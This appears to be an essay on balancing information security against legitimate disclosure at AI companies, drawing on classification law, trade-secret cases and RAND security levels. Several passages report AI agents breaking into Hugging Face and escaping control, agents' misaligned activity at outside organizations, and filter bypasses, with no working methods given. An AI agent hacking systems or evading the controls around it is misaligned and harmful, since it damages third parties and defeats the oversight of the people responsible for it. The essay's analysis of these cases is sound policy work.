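# Balancing information security and legitimate disclosure in AI companies

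## What AI companies keep secret and who has a claim to know

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied in a public letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that they did not believe they had exceeded their job mandates in dealing with outsiders.

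Disputes like this one arise because AI companies hold two kinds of information. Some of it could do serious harm if it reached a thief, a hostile government or a would-be attacker. Some of it is evidence about whether the company is behaving safely, which regulators, colleagues and the public can have a fair claim to see. Information security means keeping information from people who should not have it, and legitimate disclosure means passing it to someone who should. A company's secrecy rules (its contracts, staff policies and access controls) have to allow for both, often within a single document.

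### The kinds of information

Frontier AI companies are the few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose models. Their most concentrated asset is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the maker's monitoring or limits on use. Training methods are the recipes and computing systems that produce the weights.

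Hazardous capability information is technical detail that would materially help someone steal an AI system or cause serious harm with or through it. One example is a tested set of instructions that gets a model to plan an attack on a power grid. Information about weaknesses in safeguards falls only partly into this category. The exact method for getting past a filter is hazardous, but knowing only that the filter fails usually helps an attacker much less, and may be all that a regulator needs.

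The remaining kinds are more ordinary. Incident records are the logs and internal reviews that staff compile after a system misbehaves or an intruder gets in. Unreleased plans cover products, launch dates and deals. Facts about working conditions include pay, hours and discipline.

| Information | Who could misuse it | Who could legitimately need it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Foreign intelligence services, rival developers, criminals who want the model without its safeguards | Very few people need a copy; an outside evaluator may need to test the model |
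| Training methods | Rival developers, governments trying to catch up | Regulators and evaluators, where a method makes a model harder to monitor |
| Hazardous capability information | Anyone planning an attack | Security agencies and the staff who build defenses |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | Attackers looking for a way round them | Regulators, evaluators, other developers with the same weakness |
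| Incident records | Attackers looking for holes still open | Victims, investigators, lawmakers |
| Unreleased plans | Competitors, people trading on inside knowledge | The board; regulators, if a plan breaks a safety commitment |
| Working conditions | Hardly anyone, apart from rivals recruiting staff | Co-workers, unions, labor agencies |

The most open disputes in 2026 were over incident records. In July, AI agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state attorneys general asked for all materials on OpenAI's discovery of the intrusion, the unreleased model involved and any internal review. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained in September that OpenAI had not released the logs he had requested, and said the answers it did give revealed significant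 security errors, including poor sandboxing (isolation of the test environment from the outside world). By November, California's attorney general was suing OpenAI over unsafe testing and alleging that its agents had escaped control more than 80 times, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Victims have a more immediate claim to know than lawmakers because they may need to repair something. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reported that OpenAI had alerted more than 100 outside organizations to misaligned activity by its agents. She wrote that the company reportedly knew about an episode involving one German wiki site for months and disclosed nothing until independent researchers exposed it. An attacker can also use a log of such an event to find a route that still works, which is a reason to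 redact the log (remove parts of it before it goes to a wider audience) but a much weaker reason to withhold all of it.

### Thefts and intrusions on record

AI companies have real reason to fear leaks. The best-documented theft is by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, trial evidence showed that Ding copied more than two thousand pages from Google's network to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's custom chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one machine for training large models. During those months, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by adapting Google's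 designs. He moved the files to his personal computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charge requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of that and threw out all seven espionage counts but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On September 1 he sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. In October, while Ding was appealing his conviction, the State Department sanctioned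 his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reported five sanctioned entities in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

The judge who acquitted Ding of espionage called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That should not reassure a security team, because even a disorganized thief with ordinary staff access copied documents for most of a year and got them out. The case is weaker evidence of danger to the public, because chip and software designs help a competitor far more than they help an attacker.

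In the second case, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public, reasoning that no customer or partner information had been stolen. They also did not tell the FBI. They thought the intruder was acting privately, and they knew of no link to another country's government.

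After the intrusion, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a program manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. He said that the company had accused him of leaking other information and that the firing was politically motivated. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to the firing. No one appears to have been arrested or named as a suspect in the intrusion. The public learned of it in July 2024, more than a year after it happened, and only because two people, presumably breaching confidentiality, described it to reporters on condition of anonymity.

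A third kind of loss comes from distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that six China-based firms had used distillation on a large scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A firm can do this without an insider or a break-in, through the same service that paying customers use, so rules about what employees may say will not prevent it.

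The harm from a stolen model depends on what the model can do, and older judgments of that harm are out of date. In 2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the New York Times that her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful in someone else's hands. Two years later an unreleased OpenAI model took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Someone who stole the weights of such a model would have its hacking skill with nobody monitoring its use. This strengthens the case for guarding weights and hazardous capability information. It isn't a reason for staff to tell regulators less, because in none of these three cases did the loss come from a person reporting a danger.

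### Three reasons for secrecy, one contract

A company may keep something secret to protect the public, its business or its reputation, and these reasons deserve different weight. Outsiders can fully share the aim of protecting the public, since it concerns harm to people outside the company. Protecting the business is also legitimate, and the law supports it by recognizing trade secrets, which are information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

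Not every confidential document is a trade secret. At his trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents he copied did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret, and that prosecutors and Google were turning the company's employee rules into criminal law. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) quotes one of them telling the jury, "You can be a bad employee. That is not a crime." The jury rejected the defense on the facts, but the distinction is still sound, because a company can mark any document confidential and the label alone does not give the contents commercial value.

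Reputation is the weakest of the three reasons for secrecy. A company can reasonably ask staff not to publish unfinished findings that may turn out to be wrong. But regulators are often looking for accurate information that embarrasses a company.

In practice, a single document can contain information that is kept secret for different reasons. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose internal tests show that a new model, with a little manipulation, can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with safeguards that its own employees think are easy to bypass, and it misrepresents the test results in public. In the internal test report, the prompts that unlocked the attacks are hazardous capability information, and keeping them secret protects the public. The scores on ordinary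 tasks would interest a rival. Hiding the gap between the results and the company's public statements serves neither purpose, and an honest employee would want to report that gap.

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids a person to reveal specified information, normally covers that whole report, including both the instructions for an attack and the fact that managers ignored it. The reasons are mostly practical. Employees sign when they join, before anyone knows what they will see. A broad phrase such as "all non-public information" is easy to write, whereas sorting documents by the reason for secrecy takes judgment and staff time. A lawyer who leaves something out may also be held responsible for it later.

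Bullock and Arnold noted that agreements in the technology industry are often so broad that they appear to forbid reports that whistleblower laws are meant to protect. A court might refuse to enforce such a term, but the threat of a lawsuit can still keep an employee quiet because few people want to test the term in court at their own expense.

A non-disparagement clause goes further than a confidentiality clause because it forbids criticism of a company even when that criticism is based on public facts. Such a restriction protects the company's reputation, not its secrets. In 2024, journalists reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to accept broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms or lose equity they had already earned. The company apologized and promised not to enforce the terms.

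### Who receives the information

The same statement can be lawful, protected or a breach of contract depending on who hears it. Much of the law here concerns retaliation, which means punishing a worker for a protected disclosure or protected concerted activity, most obviously by dismissal.

A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields because of its content, its recipient and the reporter's reasonable belief. Of these, employees most easily misjudge the recipient. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, as saying that California law generally protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press.

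What employees may share with colleagues depends on the kind of information. US labor law shields workers from punishment for protected concerted activity, which is action by or for a group of workers about their pay or working conditions. Engineers who compare salaries or jointly object to their on-call hours are protected, even if the company has a general confidentiality rule. But a company can fairly restrict the details of a working attack on a need-to-know basis, giving them only to people whose work requires them.

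Reports to management or to the board stay inside the company, which keeps the secret fairly safe. The board matters when the complaint is about managers, since it can overrule them. But it may side with them, or hear only what they choose to pass on.

A regulator can compel answers and owes the company no loyalty, and the law generally gives strong protection to people who report to government. Whistleblowers can still be left unprotected because of what they report. When Bullock and Arnold wrote in mid-2025, California's main whistleblower statute covered only reports of legal violations, but much of what worried AI staff was dangerous without being clearly illegal. California has since passed legislation addressing that gap.

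An outside evaluator is an independent organization that a company lets examine its models, safeguards or incidents. The best known is METR, a nonprofit research group. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days of access. Evaluators often understand the evidence better than a government office would. But under whistleblower law they are usually private third parties, and Bullock thought that disclosures to them probably should not have legal protection. An employee who talks to an evaluator therefore depends on the company's permission. If that permission is vague, neither the employee nor the evaluator can be sure afterwards whether a given message was allowed.

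Disclosure to the press carries the most risk for both the company and the employee. A published secret cannot be made secret again, and an employee who takes safety evidence to a reporter has little whistleblower protection, although labor law can still cover workers who speak publicly about pay and conditions. Bullock and Arnold accepted a similar limit in the federal bill they supported, which would protect reports made to officials or within the company about serious dangers, but not reports to the media or watchdog groups. They wanted to avoid a law so broad that it would protect a disgruntled employee who gave technical secrets to a competitor. The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI illustrates the drawback of that limit, since executives told neither the public nor the FBI and the news came out through a newspaper.

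## Deciding which information needs protection

Companies write broad confidentiality terms partly because sorting information is work. The work is manageable if the sorter takes one fact at a time, instead of one document at a time, and answers five questions about it:

1. What harm would disclosure cause?
2. Who could cause that harm?
3. How much does the fact add to what is already public?
4. How long will that last?
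5. Who loses if the fact stays secret?

An answer to the first question should describe an event, such as "a customer could use this prompt to get instructions for making a toxin", rather than just say "this is sensitive". If the only event anyone can think of is bad press, the sorter should record the harm as "harm to the company's reputation".

The harm a disclosure could cause depends partly on who could use the information. The stolen weights of a very large model are of little use to a thief without the computers to run it, whereas anyone with an account can use a prompt that defeats a filter. To judge how much a disclosure would reveal, a company should compare it with what a competent outsider could find out with reasonable effort, which is often much more than the company has announced.

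Most secrets also need protection only for a limited time. A launch date stops being secret on launch day. A way to bypass a safeguard stops mattering once engineers have fixed it in every version still in use, which may never happen if the weights are already public. People tend to overlook the harm of withholding information because the person classifying the document seldom bears it. The person harmed may be a customer who would have patched a system, or another developer whose model has the same weakness.

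The sorter uses the first three answers to decide whether to restrict the fact, the fourth to set an end date for the restriction, and the fifth to identify people who must still be able to see the fact. The sorter then moves the restricted facts into an annex, leaving the rest of the document readable without it. In the hypothetical report on cyberattack tests described earlier, the annex would hold the prompts.

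### How the US government classifies information

The US government has sorted information in roughly this way for decades, under careful rules and with poor results. Most of the rules are in *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Obama signed and which the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the system's supervisor, publishes. The order is still in force, and in August 2026 ISOO's director described it in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) as the source of the rules on national security classification. It covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so AI companies can use it as a model, but it has no legal force over most of what they hold.

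Under the order, an official may classify information only if it falls into a listed category, such as weapons systems, intelligence sources or the vulnerabilities of infrastructure. Its release must also be reasonably likely to damage national security, and the official must be "able to identify or describe the damage". The three levels are Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Officials must leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about the need to classify it, and must choose the lower level if they are unsure which applies.

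This test is a little weaker than it looks, because the official must be able to describe the damage but only has to cite one of the listed categories on the document. A company would do better to require a written description of the damage, in a sentence that a colleague could dispute.

Each classified document carries its classification level, the identity of the person who classified it, the reason, and the date the classification ends. It must also show which portions are classified, and in practice officials mark each paragraph. When only a small part of a document is classified, officials should put that part in a separate addendum whenever practicable, so that readers without clearance can have the rest.

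The end date may be a day or an event. If the official can't name an earlier one, the default is ten years, with a possible extension to 25. No information may stay classified indefinitely, though the order makes exceptions to the time limits for the identities of human sources and for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. In practice, declassification takes longer. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, testified to the Senate that declassification at 25 years is "anything but automatic". She described several agencies each reviewing the same records, creating a massive backlog (Goitein, 2023).

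Anyone with authorized access who believes in good faith that a marking is wrong is "encouraged and expected" to challenge it. Agencies must protect challengers from retribution, offer review by an impartial official or panel, and tell them of their right to appeal to an interagency panel. This procedure does not cover prepublication review, the duty to submit writing for approval. According to ISOO, the appeals panel had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, more than half of them because an agency had missed a deadline. A company that copies the right to challenge should therefore specify what happens if nobody answers in time. For ordinary business information, the marking could lapse after 30 days without an answer, while unanswered challenges involving weights or hazardous capability information could go to someone more senior.

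Under Section 1.7 of the order, officials may not classify information, or keep it classified, to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. A company would have to leave out the clause on competition, since trade secret law exists to protect a commercial lead. It could adopt the bans on hiding lawbreaking, error and embarrassment unchanged. But these bans depend on the purpose of the secrecy, which is hard to prove when the same document is both embarrassing and dangerous. Splitting the document helps here too, because the company then has to justify the embarrassing paragraph's marking separately.

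The order's test for classifying has no counterpart to the fifth question, so an official who can describe some damage does not have to weigh it against what the public loses. A group of senators tried to change that with the Classification Reform Act of 2023. According to Augusta Free Press' *Too many government documents are classified*, the bill would have allowed information to be classified only where the expected harm outweighed the public interest.

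### Secret from the start, or open by default

Under Executive Order 13526, information is open until an official classifies it. The Atomic Energy Act reverses this for Restricted Data, a category that covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and on the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it. Read literally, the rule covers even a physicist's private notes. Congress passed the first version of the act in 1946 and kept the wartime bomb project's rigid controls, according to FAS's *Security Classification of Information*.

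Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, the Energy Department's director of classification decides whether new nuclear information is Restricted Data (RD) by considering whether it is already widely known, whether it would help an adversary or a terrorist, and whether publishing it would benefit the public. If there is significant doubt about whether to classify the information, it stays unclassified. To classify something that a private party produced without a government contract, the secretary or deputy secretary of energy must make the decision in writing, and the department must publish a notice of it. The Code also bars officials from classifying information that concerns only the environment or public or worker health and safety, a ban that AI companies could usefully copy.

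A born-secret rule suits things that are clearly dangerous by nature. The weights of a frontier model are a good candidate, because nobody needs to study each copy before deciding to guard it. If the rule covered a whole subject, such as "anything about biology", it would also restrict test scores and safety complaints. The executive order has a useful middle course for new discoveries whose danger is uncertain. An employee or contractor who produces something that seems to need classification, but who lacks the authority to classify it, protects it provisionally, and the responsible agency decides within 30 days. A researcher who finds a new way past a safeguard could do the same.

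The third model favors openness. President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 in September 1985, when officials feared that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology through open science. Under the directive, fundamental research means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and those results are to remain unrestricted to the maximum extent possible. If national security requires control over such research at universities and laboratories with federal funding, the government must classify it. The government may restrict unclassified research of this kind only where a statute allows.

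The directive's definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, so much of the work inside an AI company would fall outside it. Its principle is still useful there. Staff should be free to share a passage unless someone is prepared to mark it, give a reason and sign. A manager shouldn't be able to restrict it just by calling the topic "sensitive".

### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

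The hardest facts to make decisions about are those that outsiders can work out for themselves. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist who had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, spent six months in the late 1970s piecing together how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no security clearance, but he visited weapons plants and interviewed government employees with the Energy Department's permission. *The Progressive*, a small political monthly, sent the department his draft in early 1979. Officials replied that it contained Restricted Data, and when the editors said they would publish anyway, the government went to court.

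In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) granted an injunction in March against publishing Morland's article. He accepted that some of the material might be public, but he found concepts in the article that he could not find in print, and he gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to recognize the relevant facts and fit them together. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive approaches and build a hydrogen bomb sooner, at a time when only five countries had one. He saw no reason why the public needed construction details to debate nuclear policy. He was also struck by how unequal the two possible mistakes were, since a later court could reverse an injunction that wrongly silenced a magazine, but a nuclear war would be irreversible.

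The injunction covered only the technical portions of the article, which were short. Opinion Archives' *The United States vs. The Progressive* includes a statement from the case that the basic concept took up eleven lines of the manuscript.

The defense then pointed out that two government reports on weapon design had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years, after officials declassified them by mistake. Both sides agreed that one report contained the three concepts the government regarded as the essential secret. In June, Warren still kept the injunction in a second *United States v. Progressive, Inc* ruling (1979). He couldn't tell whether any foreign agent had read the reports, and he held that the mistake had not legally put them in the public domain. He also thought recent press articles mentioned the concepts only vaguely and as speculation, while Morland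 described all three accurately and in detail.

But other people could do what Morland had done. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote to a senator describing how much he had deduced from public sources. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed his letter that September. The government dropped its case a day later (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*), and Morland's article came out in November. No appeals court ruled on whether the injunction was constitutional.

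Warren was probably right that collating public facts can create something more dangerous than the separate facts, but his order delayed publication by only six months. Before the lawsuit, a reader of Morland's draft would have had to guess whether the design was correct. The government's own court filings confirmed that it was, as a group of scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to another senator. An AI company that demands the removal of a blog post about its safeguards likewise risks confirming that the post is accurate.

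There is some doubt about how much of the secret could be derived without inside help. Energy Department officials told Babcock and O'Toole that they suspected sympathetic laboratory scientists of helping the writers, who insisted that they had used public information.

### Secrecy that protects the institution

Officials used secrecy to avoid arguments long before section 1.7 forbade it. On July 17, 1945, Leo Szilard, a physicist at the atomic bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. They sent the petition through official channels, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held on to it, and it did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6. When Szilard asked later that month for permission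 to publish the petition, the Army told him it was secret.

The five questions have different answers for July and late August. In July the petition needed protection because it revealed that the United States had an atomic bomb. That was a reason to carry it in a sealed envelope, but not to keep it from the president, who already knew. After Hiroshima the whole world knew about the bomb, and the petition contained no design information, so the only thing left to hide was that scientists on the project had objected to using the bomb without warning.

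Two years later, an Atomic Energy Commission official put a similar motive in writing. His memo, which Goitein quoted to the Senate, concerned government radiation experiments on humans. He told staff to classify documents about the experiments as secret and to release nothing that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. A company's lawyers could easily have the same worry about an incident log.

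Much unnecessary secrecy is habit. The Navy kept a wartime report on shark attacks classified until 1958, even though it included an article already published in a museum magazine in 1916. Goitein blames lopsided incentives, since officials face harsh penalties for failing to protect information that later turns out to be sensitive, while no one has ever faced serious consequences for classifying information wrongly. People who draft NDAs for companies have much the same incentives.

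Most estimates of how much the government overclassifies are insiders' judgments. A Defense Science Board task force under the physicist Frederick Seitz concluded in 1970 that the volume of classified scientific and technical information could fall by perhaps as much as 90 percent. Rodney McDaniel, executive secretary of the National Security Council under Reagan, thought that only 10 percent of classification protected legitimate secrets. Carol Haave, a senior defense official, told a House subcommittee in 2004 that overclassification stood at about 50 percent. Oona Hathaway, a Yale law professor and former Pentagon lawyer, has estimated that only 5 to 10 percent of classified documents should be classified. Peters (2023), then chairman of the Senate committee that heard Goitein, gave a range of 50 to 90 percent, which he attributed to experts inside and outside government.

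Two other figures come from actual decisions. Blanton and Harper (2023), of the National Security Archive, a private group that requests and publishes government records, told the same hearing that the interagency appeals panel had ruled for declassification more than 75 percent of the time since 1996. But requesters presumably appeal the refusals they expect to overturn, so the rate for all classified documents could be much lower. Blanton and Harper also quoted Steven Garfinkel, a former head of ISOO, who said in 1996 that reviewers declassified far more than 99 percent of material at least 40 years old. His figure is good evidence that officials keep secrets too long, but it doesn't show how many of those secrets were unjustified when they were first classified.

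None of these numbers rests on a random sample, and I would trust only their direction.

The last government-wide counts of classification decisions are for 2017, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published in September 2026. Agencies reported 58,501 original decisions that year and 49 million derivative ones, in which staff reuse classified information and carry its marking over to a new document. That is more than 800 derivative decisions for every original one, so one careless original marking can be copied into many documents. In a company, a document template or a default setting on a shared drive has the same effect, and reviewing those defaults is probably the easiest improvement available.

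### A memo with seven facts

Suppose a safety engineer at an AI company writes to her manager three weeks before a launch. She reports that one type of disguised request gets past the new model's filter on biology questions, and she includes working examples. The model scored 78 percent on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, above the company's 70 percent threshold for extra safeguards. Her team skipped the final safety test, and a manager ordered them to record it as done. The team of five has worked 70-hour weeks for two months. A new training trick cut the model's cost by a fifth, and the launch is set for the 14th.

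The company's usual label, "confidential", would cover all of this equally. Sorting gives a different result for almost every line.

| Fact | Harm if it spread | Who may have it | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass, with examples | Users could get dangerous help | Staff fixing it; a security agency or outside evaluator able to store it safely | When every version in use has the fix |
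| Biology test score | Slight; it shows which model is worth misusing | Staff, the board, regulators and evaluators; the public at launch | Launch day |
| Skipped test | Mainly embarrassment | Staff, the board, regulators and evaluators; the public if the model launches untested | At the latest, launch day |
| Manager's order | Embarrassment and legal liability | The board, regulators and investigators | The manager's name: when an inquiry ends |
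| Workload | None that justifies secrecy | Anyone the workers choose to tell | No restriction |
| Training trick | Rivals could copy it | Staff who need it; regulators if it affects safety | When rivals know it |
| Launch date | Rivals could time their own launch | Staff planning the launch; the board and regulators | The 14th |

Information about how to bypass a model's safeguards needs to be split up, because a regulator can act without working examples if it knows what kind of harm the bypass allows and whether anyone has fixed it. Similarly, a test score can be shared, but the test questions and the model's answers may contain hazardous detail, and publishing the questions would also spoil the test for later models.

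Security is a weak reason to hide the skipped test. Disclosure would tell attackers that nobody had checked the safeguards, but they will probe a new model anyway, and the company can remove the danger by running the test. Fairness to the person accused of giving the manager's order is a reason to keep their name from wide circulation during an investigation, but it doesn't justify withholding the order from the board.

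The table describes what a sensible company rule would permit. It does not cover whether the law protects an employee who goes further, for instance to a newspaper. If the engineer moved the examples and the training trick into two annexes, she could send the rest of her memo to the board the same afternoon.

### When harmless facts add up

A security officer could fairly object that this procedure classifies facts one at a time, when an adversary can combine them. The score, the skipped test and the launch date are each fairly harmless, but an attacker who has all three can learn that a model with real skill in biology will go on sale on the 14th with its safeguards unchecked. Warren gave a good example of how much an expert can work out from limited information. The physicist G. I. Taylor calculated the yield of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

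*Executive Order 13526* allows for the objection but limits it. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items only if the combination reveals an additional connection that the separate items don't, and that connection meets the test for classification. Officials therefore still have to describe the damage that disclosure could cause. Without that requirement, the objection would justify keeping everything secret, since any fact might reveal something damaging when combined with others.

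Most of the danger in the engineer's memo's combination comes from the bypass, which is already in an annex. Without the bypass, an attacker learns mainly when to start trying. If some other combination did pass the test, the company could hold back only the piece that completes it. AI tools have made collating easier than it was for Morland. That strengthens the case for guarding an unpublished piece, but it weakens the case for restricting a compilation of facts that are all public, because somebody else will soon put them together.

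Facts can also be more useful to a regulator when seen together. A skipped test might be an oversight, and a launch date means little on its own. Together with the manager's order, they suggest that the company gave up a safety check to meet a deadline. A rule on compilations should therefore govern what the company publishes, but should never be a reason to give the board or a regulator the facts separately.

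## Limiting access instead of limiting speech

After the engineer moves the bypass examples and the training trick into annexes, her company can either limit who opens the annexes or let many people open them and forbid those people to talk about them. Limiting access looks better for both the company and its employees, because an employee who never saw a secret can't leak it and doesn't have to worry that a complaint about safety will give it away. On this view, a company that protects more by technical means can place fewer restrictions on what people say.

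Limiting access can nearly replace limiting speech for model weights. It is much less effective for ideas, because people who need an idea for their work still know it when they leave the office.

### Five controls

The simplest control is need-to-know access. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, describes a hypothetical company that has found a recipe for training models with much less computing power than its rivals use. Dr. Chen, who works on training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data. With no controls, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. Under a need-to-know rule, the head of the training team sends her a summary that answers her question, so she can do her job without having a recipe she could leak.

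Compartments formalize this habit by giving each sensitive project a codeword and a list of authorized people, which the company's computers enforce. In stricter versions, each compartment also has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who takes over every server in Chen's compartment still can't read the training team's files.

Two-person approval means that nobody can open or copy the most sensitive files alone. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, published in May 2025, lists it among more than 100 security controls adopted for a new model. The company's earlier plans, which remain on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), also called for temporary access to weights and required staff to justify each request. Two-person approval stops a single dishonest or deceived employee from taking a file, but not from repeating what they have already read.

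Access logs record who opened which files and when. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) set a goal of reaching an "eyes on everything" state by January 1, 2027. The company wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behavior by people or AI systems. Logging file access is less intrusive than monitoring what staff write to each other, but it only helps if someone acts on the logs.

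The last control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because weights are very large, a thief must either send an unusual amount of data, which triggers an alarm, or send it very slowly. Anthropic called its version preliminary in 2025.

### Why a cap protects weights but not ideas

Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, and the company caps all outgoing traffic at 1 megabyte a second. Two terabytes is 2 million megabytes, so stealing the weights would take 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. Under the same cap, a 50-kilobyte memo describing the best idea behind the model would take a twentieth of a second to send.

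Tightening the cap would not stop the memo from getting out, because even at 1 kilobyte a second, a rate at which the weights would take 63 years to transfer, the memo would take only 50 seconds. Linwei Ding copied roughly two thousand pages from Google. If each page were 50 kilobytes, all of them would pass through the original cap in under two minutes.

Even for weights, the calculation depends on some conditions. The cap has to cover all exits combined, since ten exits with separate caps would cut 23 days to little more than two. Compressing the weights to half their size before stealing them would also halve the time. And the weights have to stay inside the guarded systems, but a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said they were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, which a thief can carry out of the building.

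If a company meets those conditions, it hardly needs to restrict what people say about the weights themselves, because nobody can recite billions of numbers in conversation. It does need a firm rule against copying the file, which it can enforce mostly with automated controls.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that ideas lack a natural "size defense". For example, they wrote, an overheard phone call could have leaked the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design that most large language models use.

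### What stronger security asks of staff

RAND's security levels can be used to test whether technical protection replaces rules on speech. In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five levels for protecting model weights, each matched to a more capable attacker than the last. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worked out what it would take to protect ideas from the same attackers. The levels are cumulative, and the last column of this table gives some of the limits on staff that each level adds.

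| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's rough means | New limits on staff who know sensitive ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | An NDA that explicitly covers the ideas |
| 2 | Professional hacker acting opportunistically | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Share only with those who need to know; no insecure channels |
| 3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million; an insider has less money but more access | A separate NDA for each compartment |
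| 4 | Leading state hacking groups | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Review of publications; approval for travel; disclosure of personal relationships that could expose them to pressure |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | No discussion outside approved areas; no remote work; possibly living on site |

Limits on speech get stricter as technical controls get stronger, which is the opposite of what we would expect if limiting access could replace limiting speech. This is partly because each security level is designed for a more dangerous attacker, so every kind of protection has to increase. A company facing the same attacker could still trade one kind for another. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues described NDAs as a complement to technical controls, and I think they were right, because technical controls can't stop people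 from revealing information in conversation.

Access controls still reduce the number of people who need strict rules and the number of facts those rules must cover. Before the company had compartments, it had to bind Chen and dozens of her colleagues to silence about the recipe, but now it has to bind only the people on the training team's list. The company wastes this advantage if it still makes all its staff sign an agreement covering "all non-public information".

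The companies' published commitments fall well short of the highest security level in the table. When Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 standard (part of its own scale, separate from RAND's), it aimed to withstand sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. The same month, it amended its policy so that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, promises to maintain or improve those protections. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's level 4 for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, but Anthropic does not commit to reaching that level alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company reasons that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them.

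A 2026 security failure at Anthropic shows why ordinary access control matters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labeling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology answers. Nobody took any model weights. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and closed the route the same day. Stricter secrecy rules for employees would not have prevented this, and might have discouraged a tip like the one that ended it.

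### Groves's compartments and Klaus Fuchs

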